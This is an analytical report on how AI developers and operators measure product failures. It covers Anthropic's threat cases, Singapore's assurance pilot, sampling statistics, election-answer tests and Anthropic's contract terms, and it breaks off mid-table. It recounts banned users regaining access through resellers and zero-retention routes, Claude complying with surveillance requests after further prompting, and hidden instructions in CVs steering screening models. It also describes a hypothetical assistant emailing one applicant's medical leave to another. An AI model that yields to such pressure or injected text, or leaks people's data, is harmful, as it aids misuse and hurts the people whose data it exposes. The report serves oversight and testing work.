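In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with all related exchanges. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work can help with vaccines but also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the research was to take place at a military institute.

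The request would normally have come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a zero data retention service, which limited what Anthropic could look up afterwards. But the platform's developers also used Claude outside that service for their own work, and described the scientists as customers there. Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows about the platform from those conversations.

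Anthropic had to infer how far the research had gone. Claude later helped edit documents about the modified virus, and Anthropic took the documents as evidence that the project had moved beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator regained access within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through companies with zero-retention arrangements. The case is a single entry in the report and includes no count of the requests that Anthropic never saw.

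### How a case reaches publication

Most of the cases followed roughly the same path. An automated system flagged activity, investigators linked it to other accounts and worked out who was behind it, and Anthropic banned the accounts and later published a description of the operation.

Anthropic can automatically flag only text that it receives and can process, which depends on the access route and its retention terms. It also needs a classifier built for that kind of harm. Two of the biology cases involved research on toxins and venoms, and Anthropic's classifier did not flag most of this work because it is designed to detect known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. In another case, a buyer in Moscow used Claude to obtain restricted goods. Anthropic says such cases are hard to identify because each request looks mundane. Misuse that resembles office work is therefore likely to be missed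 at this first step.

The number of banned accounts can't be converted into a number of people or operations. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while a reseller in one of the biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators link accounts into cases, so a suspicious request that they can't connect to anything else will probably never become a case.

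When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is more informative than a list of misuse cases because it includes the harmless results. But Anthropic says only that "some" of the 35 had notable potential for harm, and the search covered only activity that it could connect to those institutions.

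Investigators also learn more about people who tell the model what they are doing. Members of three Iranian operations repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about their own operation. Published cases probably overrepresent people who reveal this kind of information.

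Some misuse goes unrecorded because Anthropic bans the account for a simpler reason. Most of the dating network's accounts were tied to resellers, and Anthropic often removes such accounts through its general enforcement against account abuse. Without an investigation, its records would show only a breach of its access rules, with no information about the 25,000 people on the apps.

The September report leaves out most of the misuse that Anthropic detects. An earlier Anthropic report analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The September report covers a partly different period and describes about six groups in its cyber section. A report that selects for novelty will leave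 out repeated operations of a familiar kind, even though these are better evidence of ordinary misuse than a single unusual operation.

The company also chooses what to publish about itself. WDBO, a radio station, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that the report came out two days after a researcher announced his resignation over safety concerns. These circumstances are a reason for caution about how Anthropic selected the cases, although many of them are unflattering because Claude did much of what the users asked.

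### Counts without denominators

Of the 832 banned accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write malware. This figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how many of Claude's users write malware, and it may not match the share among all malicious users. For example, if half of all malicious accounts wrote malware, and Anthropic caught 40% of those but only 20% of the others, two-thirds of the banned accounts would be malware writers, close to the published figure.

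Anthropic's count can also change from year to year when the amount of misuse doesn't, because the count depends on the share of operations Anthropic catches. If there were 200 operations every year and Anthropic went from catching 20% of them to catching 40%, its count would rise from 40 to 80.

Some cases do include rates. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent on that person's other requests. These rates describe one person's conversations, which Anthropic examined because they were malicious. Another malware developer might have had more or less success, and the rates don't measure how Claude responds to a recruiter.

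Even a complete count of deliberate misuse would be little help in estimating how often honest operators' products fail by accident. Nobody is misusing the screening assistant when it sends the medical-leave email, so there are no accounts to link or ban. Such failures could happen many times without appearing in a threat-intelligence report.

The honest operators in the report are mostly victims. Attackers stole API keys, the credentials that identify a paying customer, from several of Anthropic's customers, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If someone stole the screening firm's key, Anthropic would see hacking on the firm's account and, when counting misuse by customer, would attribute it to the firm until someone noticed the theft.

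Sometimes the operator doesn't know which model it is using. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. An operator that tested Kimi during that period could have measured Claude's failure rate by mistake.

### What the cases are good for

One case is enough to show that a kind of harm exists, even without a denominator. A developer that had tested Claude only on single exchanges would have had little reason to worry about the dating apps' prompt. It can now test what the model does when a user in distress seems to believe that a persona is human. The screening firm could similarly check whether its assistant claims to be a human recruiter when an applicant asks.

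Developers also use the cases to repair their safeguards. In one surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied across many sessions. Anthropic is using both cases in its safeguards and model training. It has also launched classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. Anthropic concluded from the biology cases that a classifier cannot reliably separate good from bad intentions in advanced research, and that access to the strongest biological capabilities should depend on who the user is.

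These are good reasons to publish, but Anthropic does not give failure rates from before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Sharing information about misuse also helps other companies. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya because OpenAI told it about people who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. Such information is useful even if neither company knows how many similar campaigns exist.

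### OpenAI's and Google's reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, is much narrower. It covers two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, with sections on who ran them, what they did and what effect they had. No section is devoted to total misuse or to comparing the API with ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the accounts OpenAI closed were ChatGPT accounts. The report is therefore evidence about OpenAI's own app, not about products that other companies build on its models.

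Adding up different companies' cases would not produce an accurate total either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operation may use several AI models at different stages, as the dating network did. Such an operation could appear in two companies' reports and be counted twice.

Google uses a wider range of evidence. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of tools that Google does not make. For the May edition, the group combined evidence from Gemini with its own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins. Investigators at a victim's company can find traces of AI use that the model's developer never saw, so their work is a good way to learn about hidden traffic. But including their cases makes a failure rate even harder to calculate. Google's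 total cannot be divided by the number of Gemini requests, because some of the cases did not involve Gemini.

Anthropic sometimes reports how misusers reached its models. The dating apps used API resellers, for example, while the Iranian malware developer used free Claude.ai accounts. Anthropic does not give totals for each route, so readers cannot tell from the report whether misuse is more common through the API or the app.

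### Estimating the missed share

A developer could estimate how many operations it misses by comparing its own detections with tips from outside. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks.

Suppose Anthropic finds 40 operations in a year, outsiders report 10, and 6 are on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) Together the lists contain 44 different operations. Anthropic had found 6 of the 10 that outsiders reported, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all operations, its 40 must come from a total of about 67:

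total = (found internally × reported from outside) / in both = (40 × 10) / 6 ≈ 67

About 23 operations would then be on neither list. The estimate is rough because it depends on only ten outside reports. A 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from about 26% to 88%, which puts the total between 46 and 153.

The formula also assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that Anthropic is equally likely to find an operation whether or not outsiders report it. This is rarely true, because a large or careless operation is easier for everyone to notice. The next table shows how 140 operations could produce the same three numbers.

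| Operations | True number | Found internally | Reported from outside | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 40 | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| Hard to notice | 100 | 10 | 2 | about 0 |
| All | 140 | 40 | 10 | about 6 |

The two sources are independent within each row, but the combined figures give an estimate of about 67, less than half the true total. Operations that are easy to find account for nearly all the overlap, which makes Anthropic's detection look better than it is. An operation that neither source could find, such as one that runs a downloaded model in private, would not affect the estimate.

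Other kinds of dependence raise the estimate. Anthropic often sees an influence operation while its organisers are still preparing it, and can ban them before they post anything. Outsiders then have nothing to report, so the overlap is smaller than it would be if the sources were independent, and the formula overestimates the total. A tip can have the same effect if it arrives before Anthropic's own systems could find the operation. But if Anthropic shares its findings and an outsider reports the same operation back, the overlap becomes too large and the estimate too low.

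The September report doesn't contain the numbers needed for a real estimate. Anthropic traces two of the report's nine influence operations to outside tips. These were the Kenyan campaign and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that the research project All Eyes on Wagner had reported. Anthropic found the other seven through its own work. The report shows how Anthropic first learned of each operation, but not whether its systems would have found the first two without the tips, or whether anyone sent a tip about the other seven.

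To use the method, a developer would have to log every tip, including those about operations it already knew of, and check whether its systems had flagged the activity before the tip arrived. It could also measure detection directly by having staff run harmless imitations of past operations and counting how many its systems flag. It would know how many imitations staff had run, but the result would apply only to the kinds of misuse they thought to imitate.

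Estimating the number of missed operations would still not give a failure rate for honest products. The screening firm could apply the same formula to its own accidental disclosures, using its log checks as one list and applicants' complaints as the other. Most applicants would never complain, just as most patients never report a drug's side effects. The firm could still compile both lists, but the developer normally has neither.

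## How operators test their own applications

The screening firm can test the whole product, including its prompt, documents and tools, which the model's developer usually cannot do. In February 2025, Singapore set up the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how organisations do this testing. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised the pilot. They matched 17 organisations that had built or were running AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms.

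The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes tests of 17 applications. Each tester had to come from outside the organisation and examine the application itself, not just the underlying model. Sixteen of the applications were already live, although seven had reached only a limited group of users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served the public. In most, a person checked or acted on the output before it took effect.

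IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. The pilot is good evidence of how organisations test, but it gives no failure rates.

### Choosing risks and test inputs

The organisations each began by naming the failures that worried them most. They cited accuracy for 15 of the 17 applications, content safety and breaches of industry rules for nine each, and inappropriate disclosure of data for only three. That last category would include the medical-leave email.

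Some testers started from a long list of known AI risks and rated each one for the application. Others asked the organisation what would hurt it or its users. The first method reassures a regulated bank more, but the second is quicker. The testers of both public customer-service chatbots used the second method.

Standard benchmarks were of little use for testing accuracy, because no public set of questions covers a company's internal documents. Testers used them on five applications, mostly to check for general problems such as toxic content. They simulated unusual situations for ten applications, used application-specific data for nine, and deliberately attacked seven. Finding or generating suitable inputs was by far the most common difficulty, occurring in 13 of the 17 cases.

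Two companies tested Changi Airport's chatbot, which answers travellers' questions. Guardrails AI invented types of traveller with help from airport staff, then used a language model to write large numbers of questions they might ask. PRISM Eval sent the chatbot thousands of automated attacks. The airport also measured false refusals, the share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered. Without that measure, a chatbot that refused nearly everything would have looked safe.

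### A hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital used a fine-tuned Claude model to build an application that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends when the patient should have the next examination. The testing firm SoftServe checked the application against about 100 anonymised reports for which medical experts had written the correct answers (AI Verify Foundation, *CGH x Softserve*, 2025).

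One test compared eight facts in each summary, such as the number of polyps, with the experts' answers. Another compared the final recommendation with theirs. US medical guidelines specify which findings lead to which recommendation, so SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as ordinary code and checked whether each recommendation followed from the facts in the summary. None of these tests needed a language model as a judge.

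Sometimes the recommendation was right even though the application got a fact wrong, because several findings can lead to the same advice. A tester who looked only at the recommendation would have counted these cases as successes. The same mistake could change the date of the next examination for another patient.

The work took about 30 hours, and the hospital and SoftServe concluded that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 100 reports would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. That would be a high error rate for an application that the hospital hopes to use without a person checking every summary.

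The hospital also changed its prompt slightly for the test, so that the facts came out in a format code could read. The change was probably harmless, but SoftServe therefore did not test exactly the version clinicians used.

### A tool that scores job candidates

Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells a tool that scores candidates' answers to an employer's top three interview questions. The scores go to hiring managers and not to candidates. It closely resembles the screening assistant, although Mind Interview does not use an outside developer's model to produce the scores. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes four tests by the firm Fairly AI:

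- **Bias:** Fairly AI invented candidates of different sexes and races who gave identical answers. It then calculated an impact ratio, which compares each group's results with those of the most successful group, and required at least 80%.
- **Privacy:** Reviewers read the three questions for anything that asked about age, and software scanned the tool's summaries and reasoning for ages.
- **Quality:** The testers wrote good and bad answers. Good answers had to score above the mean and bad ones below it.
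- **Consistency:** They compared the tool's scores with those from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

Using identical answers isolates the effect of a candidate's stated sex or race, but the test would miss a bias against the way some groups tend to phrase their answers. The quality test is easy to pass, since a tool that scored every good answer 51 and every bad answer 49 would pass. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini is also weak evidence, because both models could make the same mistake.

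Fairly AI left security out on the grounds that only the employer's staff use the tool. But candidates supply the text the model scores and have an obvious motive to influence the score. Hidden instructions in CVs nearly always worked on the unprotected screeners that Roy and colleagues audited.

Fairly AI also found it hard to decide how many times to repeat each test, because the model's output varied from run to run. It ran several rounds of scoring and calculated the minimum number it needed. Repeating a test shows how much the score for one answer varies, but it doesn't add new candidates, so testing 100 candidates ten times is much less informative about the tool's errors than testing 1,000 candidates once.

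### Grading the answers

Fourteen of the pilot's testers used a language model as a judge, and 13 used human reviewers, often to check the model's verdicts. A judge model is fast and cheap, but its verdicts depend on exactly what the tester asks it to measure.

Faithfulness, for example, is a common measure of whether an answer fits the documents that the application retrieved. The AI Verify Foundation notes that it can mean either that the documents support the answer or that they do not contradict it. The medical-leave email would pass under both definitions, because its statement about medical leave came from the other applicant's CV, which the search had retrieved. The operator would need to ask the judge instead whether every fact about an applicant in the email concerns the person receiving it.

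A simpler check may work better. The firm's code could label every stored passage with an applicant number and, before the model writes each email, check that the retrieved passages have the recipient's number. The pilot's testers recommend checking an application's intermediate steps in this way, particularly for agents, although four of the 17 cases lacked the detailed logs needed. The check would miss another applicant's details if a recruiter had pasted them in by hand.

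### Guidance after the pilot

IMDA put draft testing guidelines out for consultation in 2025. The draft covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. It included data disclosure even though few of the pilot's participants had made it a priority. More than 60 companies commented, and IMDA published the first full version, the voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), in January.

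OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes a successor programme that began matching companies with testers in July 2025 and is still running. Singapore has a separate framework for AI agents, and its May 2026 update added case studies of how organisations apply it, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

### What operators usually do

Organisations that volunteer for a testing pilot probably take testing more seriously than most. A broader study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 306 people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams. It focused on 86 systems that were in production or a pilot phase. Of these, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Most teams (75%) did without formal benchmarks and used expert feedback or A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare the results.

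A/B tests measure rare failures poorly, though they are reasonable for finding out which version users prefer. Suppose a new prompt halves the screening assistant's failure rate from 0.2% of sessions to 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the firm would need about 23,500 sessions with each version. At 1,000 sessions a month across both versions, the test would take almost four years.

"Human evaluation" can also mean several things. Pan and colleagues found that people often act as the final check on an agent's output, and that 68% of the systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A recruiter who approves each email will stop some mistakes, but the firm can't learn the failure rate unless it records them. It could log the total number of drafts and every draft that a recruiter edits or rejects. This would count only the mistakes that recruiters notice, and a recruiter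 who has not read the applicant's CV might easily accept the medical leave as true.

Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed measures of how common each practice is. They recruited participants through professional networks, an online course and industry events, so the sample does not precisely represent all operators, and the data are from 2025. Still, the heavy use of human review and the scarcity of benchmarks fit what the Singapore pilot found.

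### Testing before launch

To claim before launch that its assistant discloses one applicant's data to another in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, the screening firm would need about 3,000 independent test requests with no disclosures. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred test cases.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
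| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Generating 3,000 requests takes little effort, but checking the results may take a long time. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each result would need 100 hours. Many of the pilot's projects took 50 to 100 hours in total, including the time spent deciding what to test.

Testers need about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough, but that many would give only a 63% chance.

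A good product can also fail the test. If the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the claimed rate, it has a 37% chance of completing 3,000 requests without a failure. After a failed test, the firm should fix the cause and start again with new requests, because the old results came from the old version. But if it kept changing the prompt and retesting until it got a clean run, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold. A product whose rate stayed at exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass a single test 5% of the time, but would pass at least one of ten tests 40% of the time.

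A more basic difficulty is that nobody has used the product yet, so the firm has to guess what recruiters will ask and how similar their applicants' CVs will be. Its claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 applies to the requests it imagined, and may not hold for the first large employer with 400 nearly identical graduate CVs.

### Reviewing sessions after launch

Once the assistant is live, the firm can sample real use. Suppose the assistant handles 12,000 sessions in its first year. A reviewer compares the emails from 500 randomly chosen sessions with the applicants' files and finds no disclosures. The ceiling on the disclosure rate is then 3/500, or 0.6%, so up to about 72 sessions that year could still have contained a disclosure.

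That calculation assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer, or a judge model, catches only 70% of disclosures, a clean review means that the rate of disclosures it would catch is below 0.6%. The true rate could be as high as 0.6% divided by 0.7, or about 0.86%, which is 103 sessions a year.

The firm can estimate the reviewer's catch rate by planting known failures among the sessions under review. If it plants 50 and the reviewer finds 35, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. At a catch rate of 55%, the ceiling rises to 1.1%. The planted failures also need to be as hard to spot as real ones. A wrong name at the top of an email is easier to catch than a stray sentence about medical leave, so planting only obvious errors would inflate the estimate.

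A grader's missed failures are a bigger problem than its false alarms, because a person can review every session it flags, but nobody reviews the sessions it passes unless the firm samples them. Suppose a grader model reads 12,000 sessions and flags 60, and a person confirms that 12 of those are failures, or 0.1% of all sessions. If the person then checks 500 of the unflagged sessions at random and finds no failures, the rest could still include up to about 72. The evidence therefore supports a range of 12 to about 84 failures.

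The firm has to repeat the review when the product changes. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running next to new ones because upgrades could break its agents.

### Few cases or few outcomes

The screening firm can check its emails against its own records, but it handles too few sessions to measure rare failures. Even if it reviewed all 12,000 of a year's sessions perfectly and found no failures, the assistant's underlying failure rate could still be as high as 0.025%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the firm would need 300,000 sessions without a failure, which would take 25 years. The firm's position is not unusual, since 43% of the systems Pan and colleagues surveyed served only hundreds of users.

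A large developer could collect 300,000 sessions much faster, but more sessions would not help it count failures it cannot recognise from the text.

This suggests that developers are better placed to measure failures that are rare but visible in the text, such as gibberish, provided they may read it, while operators can better measure failures that depend on who received what, provided these are common enough to appear in a few hundred or a few thousand sessions. Neither can measure disclosures that happen once in 100,000 sessions without the other's help, because these are too rare for the operator's sample and the developer can't identify them from the text alone.

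### Pooling results

Operators could get around this by combining their results. Suppose 200 operators with similar products each review 500 random sessions and find no disclosures. With 100,000 sessions in total, the ceiling on their average failure rate is 3 in 100,000, or 4.3 in 100,000 if their reviewers catch only 70% of failures.

Each operator could report how many sessions it reviewed, how many failures it found, how it defined a failure and how often its reviewers caught planted failures, all without sharing any conversations. An operator whose developer retains none of its data could still report these figures as long as it kept its own logs.

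The average is weak evidence about any one operator's product, whose own ceiling is still 0.6%. If 199 of the products never disclosed anyone's data and the last did so in 0.5% of sessions, the average rate would be 2.5 in 100,000, which is within the pooled ceiling. The faulty product would have an 8% chance of passing its own review without a failure. At 1,000 sessions a month, it would disclose someone's data about 60 times a year.

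The average also gives each operator equal weight. If the faulty product accounted for half of all sessions, 0.25% of all sessions would contain a disclosure, more than 80 times the pooled ceiling. To estimate a rate for all its traffic, a developer would have to weight each operator by its number of sessions and review many more sessions at the largest ones.

The results would apply to operators outside the group only if the 200 were a random sample. They would then show that fewer than about 1.6% of all products fail in more than 0.6% of sessions. Volunteers would probably be more careful than average, so the real share could be higher. If the operators shared a judge model, one blind spot in it could also produce 200 clean reviews.

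The Singapore pilot could not have produced a pooled failure rate, because its organisers did not see the results and the testers measured different failures in very different products. Common definitions would be a first step towards such a rate, and several participants asked for standards that would let them compare results from different testers.

### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can also test AI products without the operator's help, but they need to be clear about which product they are testing, as a dispute over election information in autumn 2026 shows.

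The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven AI services answered voters' questions before the US midterm elections. The questions were Google autocomplete suggestions, used word for word. By late October, the study had collected 151,872 answers. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of a sample of October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

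The failure rate depends heavily on the definition of failure. Only 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter into, say, missing a deadline. But the services gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Counting these as failures would make the rate for Spanish speakers much higher. The 13.9% also describes the answers the researchers collected, not those voters received, since voters do not use the seven services equally.

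In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), NPR reported that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. According to NPR, the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable but limited. The app's system prompt does not apply to the API, where the customer also decides whether Claude can search the web. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that, in tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. Without search, the models would have to answer from their training data, which could easily be out of date. However, these percentages don't measure how often Claude answered correctly.

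The nonprofit's reply also matters because if the app made about as many mistakes as the API, the missing safeguards cannot explain Claude's result. Separate error rates for the app and the API would settle this if the samples were large enough. With 300 answers from each and an error rate of one in three on both, the margin of error on the difference would still be about 7.5 percentage points.

The web results measure Anthropic's own app. The API results measure a deployment the testers created, consisting of Claude and whatever prompt and tools they sent with each question. No voter uses that deployment. The closest real product would be a website whose operator had connected it to Claude with the same settings and added no election information. The API results would be more relevant to that operator than the app's results.

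The same argument arose in 2024, when journalists tested Meta's Llama 2 on election questions. Meta's spokesman said that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and that the public would use Meta AI, which mostly directed people to official sources when given the same prompts. When Proof News asked, for *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, what Meta told developers who built Llama 2 into their products, the spokesman pointed to Meta's guide to responsible use, which did not mention elections. Meta's defence was fair for its own app but did not cover products that other companies built with Llama 2.

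The difference between a developer's own app and other companies' products built on its models may grow as the developer improves the app. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials. This should make ChatGPT more accurate on registration deadlines. It would not necessarily change a product that another company had built on OpenAI's API, so a good score for ChatGPT could make that product look safer than it is.

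An outsider who wants to know about the screening assistant should therefore test the assistant itself. An employer considering buying it could load 300 invented applicants, some with very similar CVs, and have it send every rejection to addresses the employer controls. The employer would not need access to the firm's prompt or logs, because it wrote all the CVs and would notice if a rejection email mentioned another applicant's medical leave.

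## What Anthropic's terms require of operators

An employer can choose whether to test the screening assistant before buying it, but the firm that sells it accepted a contract when it bought access to a model. If the model is Claude, most of the firm's duties to the developer come from two documents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers what people may do with Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* divides responsibilities and costs between Anthropic and its business customers.

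Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who sends text to Claude, including the screening firm, the recruiters who use its product, and companies that use Claude through a cloud platform. The commercial terms apply mainly to customers with Anthropic API keys, so a firm that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock must follow Anthropic's policy but buys on Amazon's terms.

### Recommendations that a person must review

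Anthropic sets extra requirements for uses that can affect someone's health, rights, money or livelihood. It lists eleven high-risk areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status. Employment includes screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates, which is the assistant's main function.

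In these areas, a qualified person has to review Claude's recommendation before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one. This person needs the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for the result.

An experienced recruiter could probably do this for the screening assistant. The firm could build an approval step into the product or leave each employer to arrange one. The policy applies to both companies but does not divide the work between them, so each might assume the other has done it.

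Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. Hiring decisions are not among them, so a recruiter has to review recommendations to advance candidates as well as to reject them. This makes sense because advancing one applicant often means rejecting another.

Some work related to a high-risk decision is exempt. Nobody has to review an internal summary that is not itself the final recommendation, although an error in a CV summary could still lead an employer to reject an applicant. The requirements also do not apply when Claude carries out a decision that a person has already made.

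That last exemption probably covers the medical-leave email, because the recruiter had already decided to reject the applicant and asked the assistant only to write and send the explanation. Even if Claude had recommended the rejection, the recruiter could have reviewed the recommendation and correctly approved it without ever seeing the email. Either way, the firm could follow the review requirement and still send one applicant's medical history to another.

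The email might break a different rule, because Anthropic prohibits using Claude to violate privacy laws, for example by sharing personal information without consent. The policy doesn't specify whether this rule covers accidental violations.

Anthropic requires the review to be meaningful but sets no minimum time for it. A recruiter who spent ten seconds on each of 400 recommendations would finish in just over an hour. Anthropic also does not require anyone to record how often reviewers change a recommendation. Such a log would take almost no extra work and would give the firm a rough estimate of the share of recommendations in which reviewers notice mistakes.

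The applicant also has a right to know that AI produced the recommendation behind the decision. But the firm and the employer do not have to name Anthropic or Claude, so an applicant who spots a mistake may not know which developer to tell. Anthropic invites people to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email or through feedback buttons but does not require them to.

### Machines and agents

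The policy has separate requirements for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. Examples are vehicles, industrial machinery, devices that give patients drugs, and systems that control fire alarms or emergency shutoffs. Anthropic requires three controls:

- A qualified person can watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment stops or stays in a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic.
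- The equipment or a separate controller enforces limits on things like speed, force and temperature, whatever Claude's output is.

Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's limits and could cause only discomfort or inconvenience. Systems that only monitor equipment are also exempt, as are plans or code that a qualified person reviews before the equipment runs them.

These controls are easier to verify than a meaningful review, because an inspector could cut the connection and see whether the machine stops. The independent limits also reduce the harm from a mistake even if nobody knows how often Claude makes one. The nearest equivalent for the screening firm would be to check applicant numbers before each email goes out, but Anthropic does not require this.

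Anthropic's rule for software agents is more general. Operators are responsible for making sure that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including when the agents act through tools, browsers or connected systems. The firm could not excuse a prohibited email by pointing out that Claude sent it without being told to.

### Evaluating outputs and paying for mistakes

Clause D.3 of the commercial terms makes the customer responsible, before using or sharing Claude's outputs, for judging whether they suit its use and where a person should review them. The customer must also warn its users that factual statements in the outputs may be wrong and need checking.

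This clause is the closest Anthropic comes to requiring operators to test their products, but it specifies no sample size, acceptable failure rate or schedule. A firm that checked 3,000 realistic requests and a firm that tried five prompts could both claim to have evaluated the outputs. The clause also does not mention repeating the evaluation after a change of model.

Anthropic provides Claude "as is" and does not promise that its outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. If Claude made more mistakes than the screening firm expected, the firm would therefore have little basis for a claim under the contract.

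Even if a claim succeeds, the terms cap each party's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the firm pays Anthropic $40,000 a year and a fault in Claude costs it $100,000 in direct expenses and $200,000 in lost business, it could recover at most $40,000. The cap applies even to negligence, as far as the law allows.

It does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and any damages a court awards. Anthropic indemnifies its customers against claims that their paid, authorised use of Claude infringed someone's intellectual property. In return, customers indemnify Anthropic against other people's claims about data they supplied or about use that broke the policy.

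If the applicant whose medical leave was disclosed sued Anthropic, the screening firm might have to pay for Anthropic's defence, because the claim would concern a CV the firm supplied. The firm would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of the terms or violation of the law. The applicant is not a party to the contract, so the cap would not normally limit what they could recover.

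### What the two sides have to tell each other

Neither the Usage Policy nor the main text of the Commercial Terms requires an operator to measure a failure rate or report failures to Anthropic. The duties to share information are narrower:

- Under clause D.5, customers must promptly tell Anthropic if they believe someone has compromised their account or is attacking it. This would cover the stolen API keys in Anthropic's threat report.
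- Under clause D.2, customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information that help Anthropic check compliance with the Usage Policy.
- Under clause K.4, a customer that wants Anthropic to cover a legal claim must notify it promptly.

If the firm discovered that its assistant had sent sixty emails containing the wrong person's data, none of these clauses would require it to tell Anthropic unless Anthropic asked, although privacy law might require it to tell someone. The commercial terms also incorporate a data processing addendum and service-specific terms, which could add other duties.

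Anthropic could still use Clause D.2 to get some useful data. It could ask the firm how recruiters review recommendations and how often they change one, because the policy requires human review. A request for the number of gibberish answers would be harder to justify, since such answers break no rule.

The firm has some reason not to volunteer the information. By reporting the sixty emails, it could be admitting a breach of the policy, for which Anthropic may suspend a customer's access. The terms allow customers to give feedback but offer no protection to those who report their own mistakes.

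These two documents don't require Anthropic to tell operators about failures it knows of. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice of most changes to the terms, but no clause requires notice of changes in Claude's behaviour.

Anthropic also has to treat each customer's inputs and outputs as confidential, so it could not send the screening firm's transcripts to a competitor with the same problem. It could still warn other operators about a fault in general terms, without using any customer's text.

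The confidentiality clause allows Anthropic to use this text only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the terms. Enforcing the Usage Policy clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether estimating the failure rate of operators' products also qualifies, although Anthropic already publishes aggregate statistics about API traffic in its Economic Index.

The terms also bar Anthropic from training models on customers' inputs and outputs. This protects the people whose CVs pass through the assistant but makes failures harder to fix. If Anthropic found a fault in the firm's traffic, it could not add those conversations to Claude's training data and would have to write similar examples with invented applicants.

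### How other companies' terms compare

OpenAI's and Google's terms divide responsibility in much the same way. The OpenAI column uses OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, which a January 2026 version replaced. The newer terms keep the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
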